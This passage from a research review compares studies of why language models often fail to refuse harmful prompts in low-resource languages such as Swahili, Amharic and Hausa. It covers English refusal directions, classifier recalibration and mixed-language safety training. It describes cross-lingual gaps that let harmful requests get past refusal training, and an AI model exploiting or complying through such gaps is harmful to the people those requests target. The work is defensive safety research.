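LoDNA's negative results are harder to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. If harmful prompts in a language score lower on average than safe ones on the English direction, that direction should usually rank harmful prompts below safe ones. Yet Aziz and colleagues report ranking far better than chance for every low-resource language they tested. Both teams tested Swahili and Amharic on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The next table shows LoDNA's figures beside the effect of recalibration on selectivity (the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones).

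| | English signal retained (%) | Selectivity before | High-resource data only | With 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 52.3 |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen, Swahili | −1.1 | 13.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen, Amharic | −1.2 | −1.0 | 17.1 | 21.8 |

The result for Llama in Amharic fits LoDNA's conclusion, since a classifier trained only on high-resource languages did not help there. The result for Qwen in Swahili contradicts it, because LoDNA found no English signal there, yet a classifier trained without Swahili more than tripled the model's selectivity. Llama in Swahili kept the most English signal, but the same kind of classifier made it less selective. The studies also used different layers and different harmful prompts, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages where LoDNA used only English. The recalibration result deserves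 more weight on whether a usable signal exists, because the researchers used that signal to change the models' behaviour.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of the problem is recognition. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to recognition. Aziz and colleagues attribute more of it to the step from recognition to refusal, though their Qwen results in Yoruba and Amharic show that recognition can still be weak in particular cases.

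### What each diagnosis predicts for mixed training prompts

If a model barely knows a language such as Hausa, it understands mixed prompts mainly through their English words. Training on mixed Hausa–English refusals would then mainly teach the model to refuse prompts that it can read through English. Its replies to prompts entirely in Hausa would change little, and a test might show no drop in attack success because the rate on those prompts was already close to zero. The harmless half of the data, with good answers, would matter more, as would ordinary Hausa text. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites 2024 research that supports this prediction, finding that safety training mainly helped languages well represented in pretraining.

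Better language skill can also make a model more dangerous. If the model learns enough Hausa to follow a request but is trained on too few refusals, its confused replies may become harmful ones, as many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's did when the prompt included English. Developers should therefore add refusals along with the text that improves the language, and count confused replies before and after.

If a model already separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, a small number of mixed refusals might be enough to teach it to refuse. The 32 examples per class were used to calibrate a small classifier, not to train the model, so they don't show how large a fine-tuning dataset should be. This diagnosis also predicts some transfer to held-out languages. When Aziz and colleagues gave their classifier examples from one low-resource language and tested it on the others, its F1 score fell from 0.912 to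 0.908 for Gemma, from 0.843 to 0.792 for Qwen, and from 0.804 to 0.628 for Llama.

A model trained to refuse harmful prompts that mix Swahili and English might still answer harmful prompts written entirely in Swahili. Suppose the model refuses prompts that score above 8, and harmful prompts score 10 in English, 7 in a mix of the two languages and 4 in Swahili. Training on the mixed prompts could lower the cutoff to 6, so the model would refuse those but still not the Swahili ones. Nobody has measured where mixed prompts fall on this scale. If they fall in the middle, the training data should include some prompts entirely in Swahili.

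If LoDNA is right that the English signal is nearly absent, each language would need its own refusal examples, and mixed Hausa–English data would not help with Twi. But in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, results for Georgian improved without any Georgian safety data, which is evidence against this as a general rule. Results for Zulu and Hausa improved much less, but the model's weak skill in those languages could also explain that.

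Two models can fail to refuse in the same language for different reasons. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, self-distillation brought out Swahili refusals in Llama 3 8B, but Qwen 3 8B still gave mostly unusable Swahili replies. Before writing any mixed-language data, a developer could check for this second problem with little effort by sending the model harmless questions in the language and asking a native speaker how many of the replies make sense.
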